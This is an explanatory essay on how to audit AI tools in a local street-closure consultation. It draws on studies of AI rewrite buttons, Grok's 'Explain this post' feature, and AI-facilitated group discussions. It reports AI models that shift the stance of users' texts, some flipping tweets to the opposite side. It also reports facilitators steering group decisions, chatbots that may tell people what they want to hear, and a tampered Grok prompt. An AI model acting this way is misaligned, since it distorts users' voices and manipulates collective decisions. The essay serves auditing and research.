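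### When the two tests disagree

Suppose the AI writes that "residents raised a range of concerns about safety, trade and traffic", and all 12 original residents rate this 3 out of 5. The individual test shows no gap between the parents and the shopkeepers. An auditor who looked only for gaps would approve the summary, although equal ratings can mean that a text is equally vague for everybody. The four shopkeepers would all give a 5 to a sentence with a specific point they had made, that vans couldn't reach their shops. The summary fails the group test because the shopkeepers are a large enough group to have a claim and that sentence would serve them better.

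The opposite can happen with a summary that covers the crossing, the cars' speed and the vans. It passes the group test with a value of 0.75. The parents and shopkeepers rate it at 4 or 5, but the three commuters rate it at 1. The individual test reveals this problem, while the group test misses it because the commuters are one person too few to have a claim. The summary leaves out a quarter of the residents, which the council may well consider too many.

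A mention can also give too little detail. "Shopkeepers are worried about deliveries" may pass the group test if the auditor counts it as a point the shopkeepers approve of. The florist may still rate it 2, because her point was that flowers spoil in a van that has to wait until evening.

The auditor can combine the two tests by using residents' ratings as the utilities. Residents can't rate 1,000 questions, but they could rate those on the list and a dozen that the algorithm identifies as the strongest alternatives. The ratings would replace utilities guessed from text similarity, at least for the questions most likely to reveal a failure. They would also reflect the views of people who never proposed a question, such as those who came to the meeting only to listen.

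## Testing whether AI edits and explanations lean to one side

Residents on Mill Street read each other's comments as well as the official summary, and many of those comments were revised using the button that suggests a rewrite. Suppose the website adds a second button that gives readers background on a comment. The edits or the explanations could favour the closure, and no single resident would see enough of them to notice a pattern.

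### Scoring a text before and after an edit

An auditor can test the rewrite button the way Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their nine models, by scoring each text before and after the edit and averaging the differences (a paired test).

The texts came from two existing collections whose creators had recorded which side each text took. One holds tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other holds single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, legal marijuana, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Together they cover 13 topics. The models improved the tweets and turned the sentences into posts.

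The nine models come from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Anyone can download all of them except OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The instruction to preserve the user's voice and meaning was in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions that precede the user's request. The request had three wordings, which asked the model to improve the tweet, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model answered each wording five times, so every text had up to 15 rewrites per model.

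Here is the same test on four invented comments from Mill Street, where 1 is fully for closure.

| Comment | Original | Average of 15 rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A van nearly hit my daughter at the crossing" | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| "Cars have ruined this street" | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.03 |
| "How am I meant to get my flowers delivered?" | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| "Stupid idea, leave the street alone" | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |

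The average change is +0.08, so the button has a directional bias towards closure. It makes supporters sound more convinced and opponents less so.

Four comments are far too few. More rewrites of the same four would not help much, because rewrites of one comment tend to resemble each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues used up to 200 texts from each side of a topic. They estimated the average change with a statistical model that lets each text and each wording of the request have its own typical effect. If the change varies from comment to comment with a standard deviation of 0.15, an auditor with 400 comments can estimate the average to within about 0.015. With 40 comments the margin is nearly 0.05, so the audit could miss a bias that matters.

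Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that crossed 0.5 from their main calculation, reasoning that few people would post a text that contradicts their own view. This makes the estimate cautious because it omits the worst edits: an opposing comment at 0.40 can rise by at most 0.10 before it drops out of the average. They therefore repeated the analysis with these flips included, and their conclusions held. The auditor on Mill Street should report the average change and the rate of flips separately, because a resident in a hurry may post a rewrite without reading it closely.

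### Which way the models leaned

Gemma-3-12b-it, the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined most closely, moved tweets towards "in favour" on five of the six topics and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The table shows the direction of the bias by giving the share of rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original.

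| Topic | Model | Against → in favour | In favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | gemma-3-12b-it | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Feminism | gpt-5.6-luna | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | gemma-3-12b-it | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Climate change | gpt-5.6-luna | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | gemma-3-12b-it | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| Death penalty | gpt-5.6-luna | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | gemma-3-12b-it | 1.3% | 19.3% |
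| Atheism | gpt-5.6-luna | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some edits blatantly reverse a tweet's position. A Llama model turned a tweet with a hashtag calling abortion murder into one with the hashtag #ProChoice. A Ministral model turned a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, tagged as a climate change hoax, into an earnest call for climate action.

Gemma also made tweets more favourable to Donald Trump, which doesn't fit a general left-wing lean. A simpler explanation may be that polishing makes a text more positive, and positive texts tend to read as support. When a Qwen model edited a tweet asking Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails, it added "Can't wait to vote for you", which raised the score from 0.72 to 0.98. The same effect could explain the results on atheism, because many of the tweets in favour of it mock religion. Gemma rewrote one that said Jesus "wasn't real" as a respectful remark about his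 influence on history.

Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the auditor on Mill Street easily could by running cheerful and rude comments from each side through the button. For opponents of the closure, these might be "I love being able to park outside the florist" and "This plan is idiotic". If the button shifts only the rude comments, the problem is tone, and it will disadvantage whichever side writes more angrily.

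### How far to trust the scores

The result depends on the software that scores the texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers for each topic, each using a different embedding model. Each classifier compares a text's embedding with two averages, one for the human texts in favour and one for those against, and returns a confidence score that the text is in favour. The stance score is a weighted average of the five confidence scores.

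The score therefore measures how clearly a text resembles one side's writing, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the writer feels. The classifiers might give a strong supporter's text only 0.70 because of misspellings, and 0.90 once the spelling is corrected, even though the opinion is unchanged. As with the reward model, such errors matter most when they affect one side more than the other, for example if that side writes more sarcastically or if polished prose in general happens to resemble its tweets.

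The classifiers put 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the web sentences on the correct side. Accuracy was lowest, at 81.6%, for tweets about feminism. As a further check, Tsirtsis and colleagues trained the abortion classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other, and accuracy stayed above 83% in both directions. They also instructed Gemma to hold views at seven points from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As the instructed views became more liberal, the measured bias in its edits shifted in favor of Clinton and against Trump, as expected.

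The second check is good evidence that the scores respond to real changes in stance. It's weaker evidence that a score change of zero means the stance didn't change, since a scale that always reads 0.05 too high would also pass. All the accuracy figures come from texts written by people, but one text in every pair in the test is AI-written.

One remedy is to have people rate the text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had human readers rate political paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The readers rated AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100. This shows that AI edits change what readers think a writer believes, and because people gave the ratings, the effect isn't an artefact of software. However, the figures measure distance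 from the middle, so they don't show whether the edits lean to one side.

Another remedy is to compare AI edits with human ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and three language models revised the same 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. The study used embeddings to measure meaning in general, so the shared direction is not necessarily a shift toward one side of the debate.

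On Mill Street, the auditor could ask a copy editor to correct only the spelling and grammar in the same comments that went through the button. If the classifiers' scores shift by +0.05 after those corrections, most of the button's +0.08 shift may come from the scoring.

### Instructions to preserve the meaning

Every model in the paired test already had an instruction to keep the user's meaning, so that instruction alone isn't enough. Röttger and colleagues tested a longer, 113-word instruction specifically about preserving the writer's stance. AI edits exaggerated writers' positions by 6.2 points with the longer instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

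Another method worked better but took more computation. The system generated several drafts, predicted how readers would perceive the stance of each, and picked the draft closest to the writer's own position. This reduced the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A company that measures success by how often residents accept the AI's rewrite would therefore rate the fairer version as worse.

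Limiting the tool to corrections doesn't guarantee that it will preserve the writer's meaning either. In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced a tool for enhancing posts, which it had offered for over two years, with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). That is probably an improvement, but Abdulhai and colleagues found changes of meaning even when they asked only for grammar edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. A Claude Haiku model, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

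The auditor should also ask whether readers could correct for the bias if they knew about it. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, a 2026 study of emotional signals, distinguishes a shift, which a reader can learn to undo, from a collapse, which destroys the information. If the Mill Street button adds 0.1 to every comment, the councillors can subtract it, but if it turns comments at 0.2 and 0.4 alike into 0.5, no correction can tell the two residents apart. In the study, retraining software readers on messages polished by one Llama model recovered nothing of the intensity of emotion or distress.

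### Why opinion questionnaires are not enough

A simpler audit would ask the model whether streets should be closed to cars. Many published tests of political bias in language models work this way, and a company could use one to argue that its model is neutral.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked how well a model's expressed opinions predict the bias in its edits. They had each model complete a sentence beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the result with the same classifiers. Across combinations of model and topic, the correlation between expressed opinion and bias in edits was 0.41. Opinions do seem to carry over into edits, but they account for only about a sixth of the variation. The correlation is also based on few cases, because there were only six topics and the models mostly agreed with each other about them.

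The clearest exception is atheism. The models expressed positive opinions of it when asked but tended to shift people's tweets against it, so an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would have predicted the opposite bias. Similarly, a model that declines to take a view on the Mill Street closure could still rewrite the florist's complaint as a cheerful suggestion.

### How a small bias can grow

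Edited comments can feed the loop that Grossi describes, in which what residents read in one round shapes what they write in the next. To study it, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence from 1990. In each round, every person combines the opinion they started with and the opinions they see around them:

new opinion = λ · initial opinion + (1 − λ) · average opinion seen

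The number λ is a person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. Without AI, people see each other's real opinions. With AI editing every post, they see this instead:

opinion seen = m · real opinion + (1 − m) · ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the opinion that its edits leave unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing. If m is 0.8, a fifth of what people hear from others effectively comes from the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes position.

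Suppose every resident starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.3, m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.7. A single edit moves the average comment by 0.2 · (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. A paired test would find this one-off bias.

| Round | Average opinion seen | Average opinion held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| After many rounds | 0.591 | 0.564 |

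The town settles 0.064 above where it would otherwise have stayed, although no single edit of a comment at 0.5 adds more than 0.04. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved a general formula for the final result:

lasting shift = one-off bias · (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With the numbers above, this is 0.04 · 0.7 / 0.44, or about 0.064. If stubbornness is 0.6 instead, it is 0.04 · 0.4 / 0.68, or about 0.024, so the same button affects opinion less than it affects the text. At m = 0.8, the bias grows only if stubbornness is below about 0.44.

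Making the edits weaker reduces the lasting shift by a smaller proportion than the one-off bias. If m is 0.95, the one-off bias falls to 0.01, a quarter of its earlier value, while the lasting shift falls to 0.021, about a third of its earlier value. The direction of the bias also depends on residents' starting opinions. If they start at an average of 0.8, the original AI, with its neutral point at 0.7, pulls them away from closure by 0.02 per edit. This is another reason to report the result for the real mix of opinions on Mill Street as well as for a balanced sample.

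The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits every post, and that each person's total influence on others equals others' total influence on them. To relax these assumptions, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on real networks, the main one having about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They used their paired tests to estimate how Gemma shifts opinions at each point on the scale. In the main scenarios, 60% of users always posted edited text.

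The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias. On abortion, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The effect was strongest where opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The figure of 8.9 is the largest across many settings. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't by itself mean that opinion moved far. For example, a one-off bias of 0.005 that grew to 0.045 would give a ratio of 9. More importantly, the experiments simulated changes in opinion and did not measure them in real people. The network and the edits are real, but the users' initial opinions, stubbornness, use of the AI and influence on each other are all assumptions. The simulated users take what they read at face value, even when it sounds like AI, and hear no news from outside. The researchers also assigned opinions at random, whereas real people tend to follow those who agree with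 them. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a live platform.

Other researchers have tested the basic Friedkin–Johnsen model on human groups, so it isn't an arbitrary choice. But I would not use it to predict a shift in public opinion for the council.

A three-week consultation would end long before opinions settle. If residents read and write only twice, the example above reaches 0.544. The loop matters more for a platform that a city runs for years.

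### The audit of "Explain this post"

An explanation doesn't change the original text, but it can change how people read it. When X users press "Explain this post", Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, returns three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues could audit this from outside because X had published the feature's prompt.

They took 78 tweets about abortion from their earlier collection, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, all still online and each from a different account. They inserted each tweet's address into the published prompt and sent it to a Grok model through xAI's API, the interface that developers use, with web search and X search switched on. Five repetitions of three points for each of 78 tweets gave 1,170 claims. The stance classifiers couldn't cope with so many neutral claims, so another language model, gpt-5.4, sorted them into pro-choice, neutral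 and pro-life, guided by five examples of each. (One of the pro-life examples appears twice in the list.)

For pro-choice tweets, 35% of Grok's claims supported the tweet's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life tweets, most supported the tweet's side and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues summarise these results with two measures.

- The support bias is the share of supporting claims for pro-life tweets minus the share for pro-choice tweets. They estimated it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38.
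- The opposition bias is the share of opposing claims for pro-choice tweets minus the share for pro-life tweets. They estimated it at 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08.

Grok therefore leaned towards the pro-life side mainly by supporting pro-life tweets more often, and only slightly by contradicting pro-choice ones. The intervals are wide because claims about the same tweet resemble each other, so the 1,170 claims carry much less information than 1,170 independent claims would. The tweets are from 2016 and cover a single topic.

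Both measures treat equal support for the two sides as neutral. That is the right standard for an edit, because the text belongs to the writer, but it's debatable for an explanation. If the evidence favours one side, or if one side's tweets contain more claims that a search can confirm, an accurate explainer will support that side more often. The figure of 0.24 could therefore reflect bias in Grok or differences between the tweets.

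### Removing one instruction at a time

The next step avoids most of this difficulty because it compares Grok with itself on the same tweets. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times, each time leaving out a different one of the four guidelines in X's prompt.

Including the first guideline, to provide relevant and surprising context, produced more neutral claims. Including the fourth, to provide scientific studies and data, produced fewer. The third guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for unapologetically holding an unpopular view. Including it increased pro-life claims and reduced pro-choice and neutral ones. It raised the support bias by 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28) and the opposition bias by 0.05. No other guideline significantly raised both biases, and neither bias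 was statistically significant without the third.

This is strong evidence that the guideline caused most of the lean, even though it doesn't mention abortion. It doesn't show that Grok is neutral without the guideline, since a test with 78 tweets could easily miss a smaller bias. The effect may depend on what this model treats as a mainstream narrative, so the same guideline might make another model lean the other way.

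The company on Mill Street could run the same test on its own explanation button. Suppose the prompt has four instructions, and the auditor counts how often the explanations support the comment they explain.

| Instructions in use | Support for comments favouring closure | Support for comments opposing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 52% | 30% | 22 points |
| Without "be brief" | 51% | 30% | 21 points |
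| Without "define technical terms" | 53% | 31% | 22 points |
| Without "avoid the obvious" | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| Without "cite published research" | 34% | 31% | 3 points |

The instruction to cite research causes nearly all the gap, perhaps because most of the studies the model finds come from cities that closed a street and were pleased with the result. Nobody wrote the instruction to favour the closure, and removing it would leave residents less informed. The council might prefer to keep it and require each explanation to include where the studies come from. The auditor's job is to show the council that keeping or removing the instruction affects the balance.

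As with the critiques from the florist and the baker, removing one instruction at a time can miss a cause when two instructions have the same effect. For example, the prompt might also say "mention effects on health", and that could bring in the same studies. The auditor can catch this by testing every combination, which for four instructions means 16 versions of the prompt instead of five. That is impractical for a long prompt, where it makes more sense to remove groups of related instructions and then search within any group whose removal changes the output.

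If the gap remains after the auditor removes every instruction, it probably comes from the model or the material it retrieves. The auditor can test this by changing the model or switching off the search.

### When the published prompt is not the whole prompt

These tests require the prompt the operator actually uses. IT-Online reported that xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after someone changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and it started posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). So even an honest operator may not always know which instructions its system is following.

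The New York Times ran an earlier audit than Tsirtsis and colleagues, which was possible because Grok's prompts had been published. The Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts xAI had used on different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times report quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tsirtsis and colleagues later found a pro-life lean in Grok's explanations. The two audits don't contradict each other, because they used different versions of Grok, but an auditor who had used the answers to predict the explanations would have been wrong.

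The published record of Grok's prompts also had gaps. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok on a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line never appeared in the published prompt history. He blamed a manual publishing process and suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

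In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok and an OpenAI model whom to vote for in nearly 500 American elections. Convovo found invisible instructions added to some of the Grok requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of the races, but without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. An auditor who reruns a prompt therefore needs the same search tools, and may still get different results a month later because the web has changed.

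OpenAI objected that the study had tested the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). The objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to the audit of "Explain this post", which reconstructed the feature rather than using the actual button on X.

On Mill Street, the auditor can compare explanations from the live button with those from the replayed prompt. If 100 explanations collected from ordinary residents' accounts show the same gap as 100 from the replayed prompt, the reconstruction is probably close enough to use for finding the cause. If the live explanations lean towards closure by 22 points and the replayed ones by 3, the prompt the company handed over is missing something. Without any prompt, the auditor could still measure the lean from the live button, but couldn't look for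 its cause by removing instructions.

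## Measuring whether the AI changes what people decide or believe

Suppose the paired test finds that the rewrite button moves Mill Street comments towards closure by 0.08. This doesn't prove that any resident changed their mind, because people will post text they don't fully mean. A florist may post a rewrite that is more favourable to the closure than she is, and still vote against it. Röttger and colleagues gave 1,501 British adults AI-written opinion paragraphs and asked them to edit each one until it reflected their own view. The writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and their edits were usually small. Many of the unedited paragraphs may have matched the writer's view, but some were probably just close enough.

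Comparing residents who used the button with residents who didn't would not show whether the button changes opinions, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose 80% of parents favour closure, compared with 40% of everyone else. Parents are short of time, so they make up 60% of the button's users but only 20% of non-users. Then 64% of users and 48% of non-users favour closure, a gap of 16 points, even if the button has never changed anyone's mind.

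Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the button, both groups will have about the same share of parents, and of people with any other trait the auditor forgot to measure. The auditor should compare everyone who got the button, including those who never pressed it, with everyone who didn't get it. Dropping the people who never pressed it would bring back the original problem. On a shared website, residents without the button still read edited comments, which could shift their opinions too and hide part of the effect, so it is better to randomly assign whole discussion groups that can't see each other's messages.

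### An experiment with real money

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three decide how to share $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three new charities in each. Members privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed the division in a text chat for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the real money went.

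In the model experiment, 204 participants had a different AI facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. In the style experiment, 675 participants had one round with a Gemini facilitator that summarised, one with a Gemini facilitator that followed a set of principles, and one without a facilitator, in random order. The principles told the AI to step in when a discussion went wrong, for example when one member stayed quiet or everyone agreed without giving reasons. (The 879 participants were 846 different people, because some took part twice.)

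The main outcome was how much consensus, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose during the discussion. These are the averages from the style experiment.

| Facilitator | Rise in consensus | Human messages per round | Inequality of participation | "I felt heard" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 15.0 | 2.22 | 4.5 |
| Summarising | 31.8 | 14.0 | 2.39 | 4.4 |
| Principles | 26.4 | 14.0 | 2.14 | 4.4 |

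Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly compared with having no facilitator. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but by these averages the principles facilitator did slightly worse than no facilitator. The task also left little room for improvement, since the median group without AI finished in perfect agreement.

An AI facilitator may help more when people know different things. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them to find the best one. The facilitator, GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, but was not given the right answer. All three members chose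 correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) when the AI wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote to each member privately. Groups with AI were also more likely to vote unanimously.

There is no correct answer against which to score a decision about closing Mill Street. But the residents know different things, the florist about deliveries and the parents about the crossing, and in that respect they are more like the hiring groups than the charity groups. Parisi and colleagues' finding on consensus is therefore a poor guide to whether a facilitator would help them.

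### The same agreement on a different decision

A consensus score measures how close people's views are to each other, but not what they agree on. Three residents who would each spend 20% of the street budget on a delivery bay agree perfectly, and so do three who would each spend 60%.

Parisi and colleagues found that the AI changed what groups decided but left consensus about the same. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of a round's budget with the principles facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. The effect in money was small, because only a third of the groups discussed the charity under each condition. By a rough calculation, the charity would have received about $65 more than the $712 it got from the style experiment if neither facilitator had been used.

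The researchers noticed in the transcripts that facilitators often restated the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones, and they suggest this as an explanation for the shifts. Suppose two residents would spend 20% on the delivery bay and one would spend 60%. If the facilitator writes that proposals range from 20% to 60%, one person's number gets as much prominence as the number two people chose. The group may then settle on 40%, although the average proposal was 33%. The AI has steered the group without suggesting a number of its own, so an instruction not to suggest numbers, which the summarising facilitator had, doesn't prevent this. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, as this explanation would predict.

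If repeating numbers caused the shift, the summarising facilitator should have produced the largest one, but the principles facilitator produced a larger one. The difference of 1.7 points may be chance. But the principles facilitator most often stepped in when people agreed without giving reasons, and asking for reasons could favour causes that are easy to defend in a sentence. An auditor could test the two explanations by giving some groups a facilitator that recaps reasons but never repeats numbers. If the shift disappears, repetition was probably the cause.

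### Why the steering result is exploratory

Parisi and colleagues planned to test consensus, preferences and the conversation itself, but not individual charities, and they call the charity results exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons. If the AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one passed the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for the Global Fund for Women has a p-value below 0.001, so it would pass even if the threshold were divided by 18.

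That p-value may be too low, however, because it comes from a Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations. The allocations of three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent. Suppose allocations have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 225 people in each condition, a gap of 5.5 points is nearly four standard errors. If the members of every group agree perfectly, each condition effectively has only 75 observations, and the same gap is 2.2 standard errors. The p-value is then about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. An auditor should analyze one figure per group to avoid this problem.

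The evidence that Gemini moved money towards an animal welfare charity in the model experiment is weaker still. Every group in that experiment had an AI facilitator, so the researchers apparently took the comparison groups from the style experiment. Random assignment within each experiment does not rule out differences between the two experiments that could explain the result.

A confirmatory test avoids such doubts because the auditor makes the choices before seeing any data. For Mill Street, the auditor would write down:

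- the outcome, which could be the change in a group's average stance on full closure between private answers before and after the discussion
- the comparison, between groups that the auditor randomly assigns to the facilitator or to no facilitator
- the statistical test, with the group as the unit, and the correction if there is more than one outcome
- the number of groups, and what happens to a group when a member leaves
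- the smallest shift that the council would care about

Groups differ by chance before a discussion begins, so it is important to measure change from people's private starting positions. Parisi and colleagues compared only the allocations after the discussion.

Córdova and colleagues preregistered a prediction that groups with AI would share more private information about the best candidate. Groups with a shared AI facilitator mentioned 2.3 such facts on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). Groups with private AI facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without AI. Because the researchers had preregistered this outcome, they could not quietly replace it with one that showed an effect for both types of facilitator.

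### How many groups a test needs

Parisi and colleagues calculated the number of groups they needed, G, with a standard formula and rounded up:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, measured as the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. The value z₁ comes from the significance threshold, which gets stricter as the number of comparisons rises. The value z₂ comes from the desired chance of detecting a real effect and is 0.84 for an 80% chance.

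| | Model experiment | Style experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2.39 + 0.84 = 3.24 | 2.24 + 0.84 = 3.08 |
| Smallest effect, d | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups needed | 10.47 / 0.1225, so 86 | 9.51 / 0.0361, so 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Chance of detecting d with those groups | 69% | 73% |

The researchers recruited enough people, but they had to exclude a whole group whenever one member dropped out. The style experiment lost about 15% of its groups this way. An auditor who needs 264 groups and expects the same loss should recruit 311.

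The shortfall is modest and doesn't overturn the finding on consensus, but it means the experiments had more than a one in four chance of missing an effect of the target size. They were also not designed to detect steering on a single charity.

Mill Street needs a different calculation. The charity groups could meet both with and without AI because they had new charities each time, but residents can have only one first discussion of the closure. The auditor therefore needs two separate sets of groups, each twice as large as the formula gives. Suppose the change in a group's average stance has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the council would care about a shift of 0.05. Then d is 0.33, and a single comparison at the 0.05 significance threshold needs 142 groups with AI and 142 without.

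Few local consultations have 284 discussion groups. With 20 groups on each side, the test would reliably detect only shifts of 0.13 or more, so a company could truthfully announce that an audit had found no significant effect even if the AI had caused a smaller shift. The auditor would do better to test the facilitator on recruited participants before the consultation opens, or to pool several towns that use the same system. The report should give a range and not just a verdict. If the 284-group test puts the shift between −0.025 and 0.045, the council can rule out the 0.05 shift it was worried about.

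### Feeling included

Participants in the style experiment preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, and many said this was because it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because participation was about as unequal as before. They measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages each member of a group sent, and the table above shows no consistent fall. In an average round, the summarising facilitator also wrote more than the three humans combined (186 words to 128).

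The evidence for the illusion is weaker than the name suggests, though. Participants rated whether they had felt heard directly after each round, and their ratings were no higher with AI. They mentioned inclusion mainly when explaining afterwards why they preferred the AI, and someone who has to justify a preference may pick a reason that sounds good. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI steered them, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

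Counting messages also has limits, because a resident can write ten messages that everyone ignores or one that decides the matter. The auditor should also measure influence, by checking how far the group's final position moved towards each member's private starting position. If the florist writes more with a facilitator but the group ends up just as far from her starting position as it did without one, the facilitator has increased her participation but not her influence.

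Satisfaction is also a poor way to choose between models. In the model experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which sent five or six messages a round, to Haiku, which sent two. Consensus rose by 27.9 points with Haiku, 26.2 with Gemini and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini. Those differences may be due to chance, but a company has no reason to assume from these results that the facilitator people like best is the one that helps them most.

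### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

If a good experiment shows that the AI changes residents' minds, the council still has to decide whether to object, because the residents may have learned something. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing the AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, where people hear from experts and from citizens who disagree with them. They argue that if an AI moves people in the same direction as the polls do, its influence is probably desirable. This comparison doesn't require anyone to settle which side of the issue is right.

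The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concern how AI chatbots should behave, and the rest cover elections, climate, taxes and benefits. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six AI models for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. A random quarter chatted about travel instead of the proposals.

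Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. The association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It didn't appear among people who had talked about travel, so it depended on discussing the topic. The six models, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, did not differ significantly in their overall influence.

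An association of this kind can coexist with a bias, as these invented shifts for Mill Street show.

| Proposal | Shift in a deliberative poll | Shift after talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the traffic | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Close the street in school hours | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Close it at weekends | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Close it completely | −0.6 | +0.1 |

The correlation is perfect, but the AI's effect on support for each proposal is half the poll's effect plus 0.4. As a result, support for the two bigger closures rises with the AI, whereas it fell in the poll. A council that saw only the correlation would approve the AI, so the auditor should report the shifts for each proposal.

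Two processes can also shift average opinion by the same amount while moving individuals in opposite directions. Suppose a deliberative poll moves supporters of a closure from 8 to 7.5 and opponents from 2 to 3.5, while a chatbot moves supporters from 8 to 9.5 and opponents from 2 to 1.5. If the camps are equal in size, the average rises by 0.5 in both cases, but the gap between the camps shrinks from 6 points to 4 with the poll and grows to 8 with the chatbot.

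Hewitt and colleagues found a milder difference of this sort. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, but the rise was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). The evidence therefore shows that talking to the AI didn't bring people together, but it is too weak to show that the conversations polarised them.

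The researchers suspect, but did not test, that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. If so, the match is less reassuring, since people trust deliberative polls largely because participants hear from others who disagree with them. However, the association also held within each party and among people with similar starting views, so the AI was not simply confirming what people already thought.

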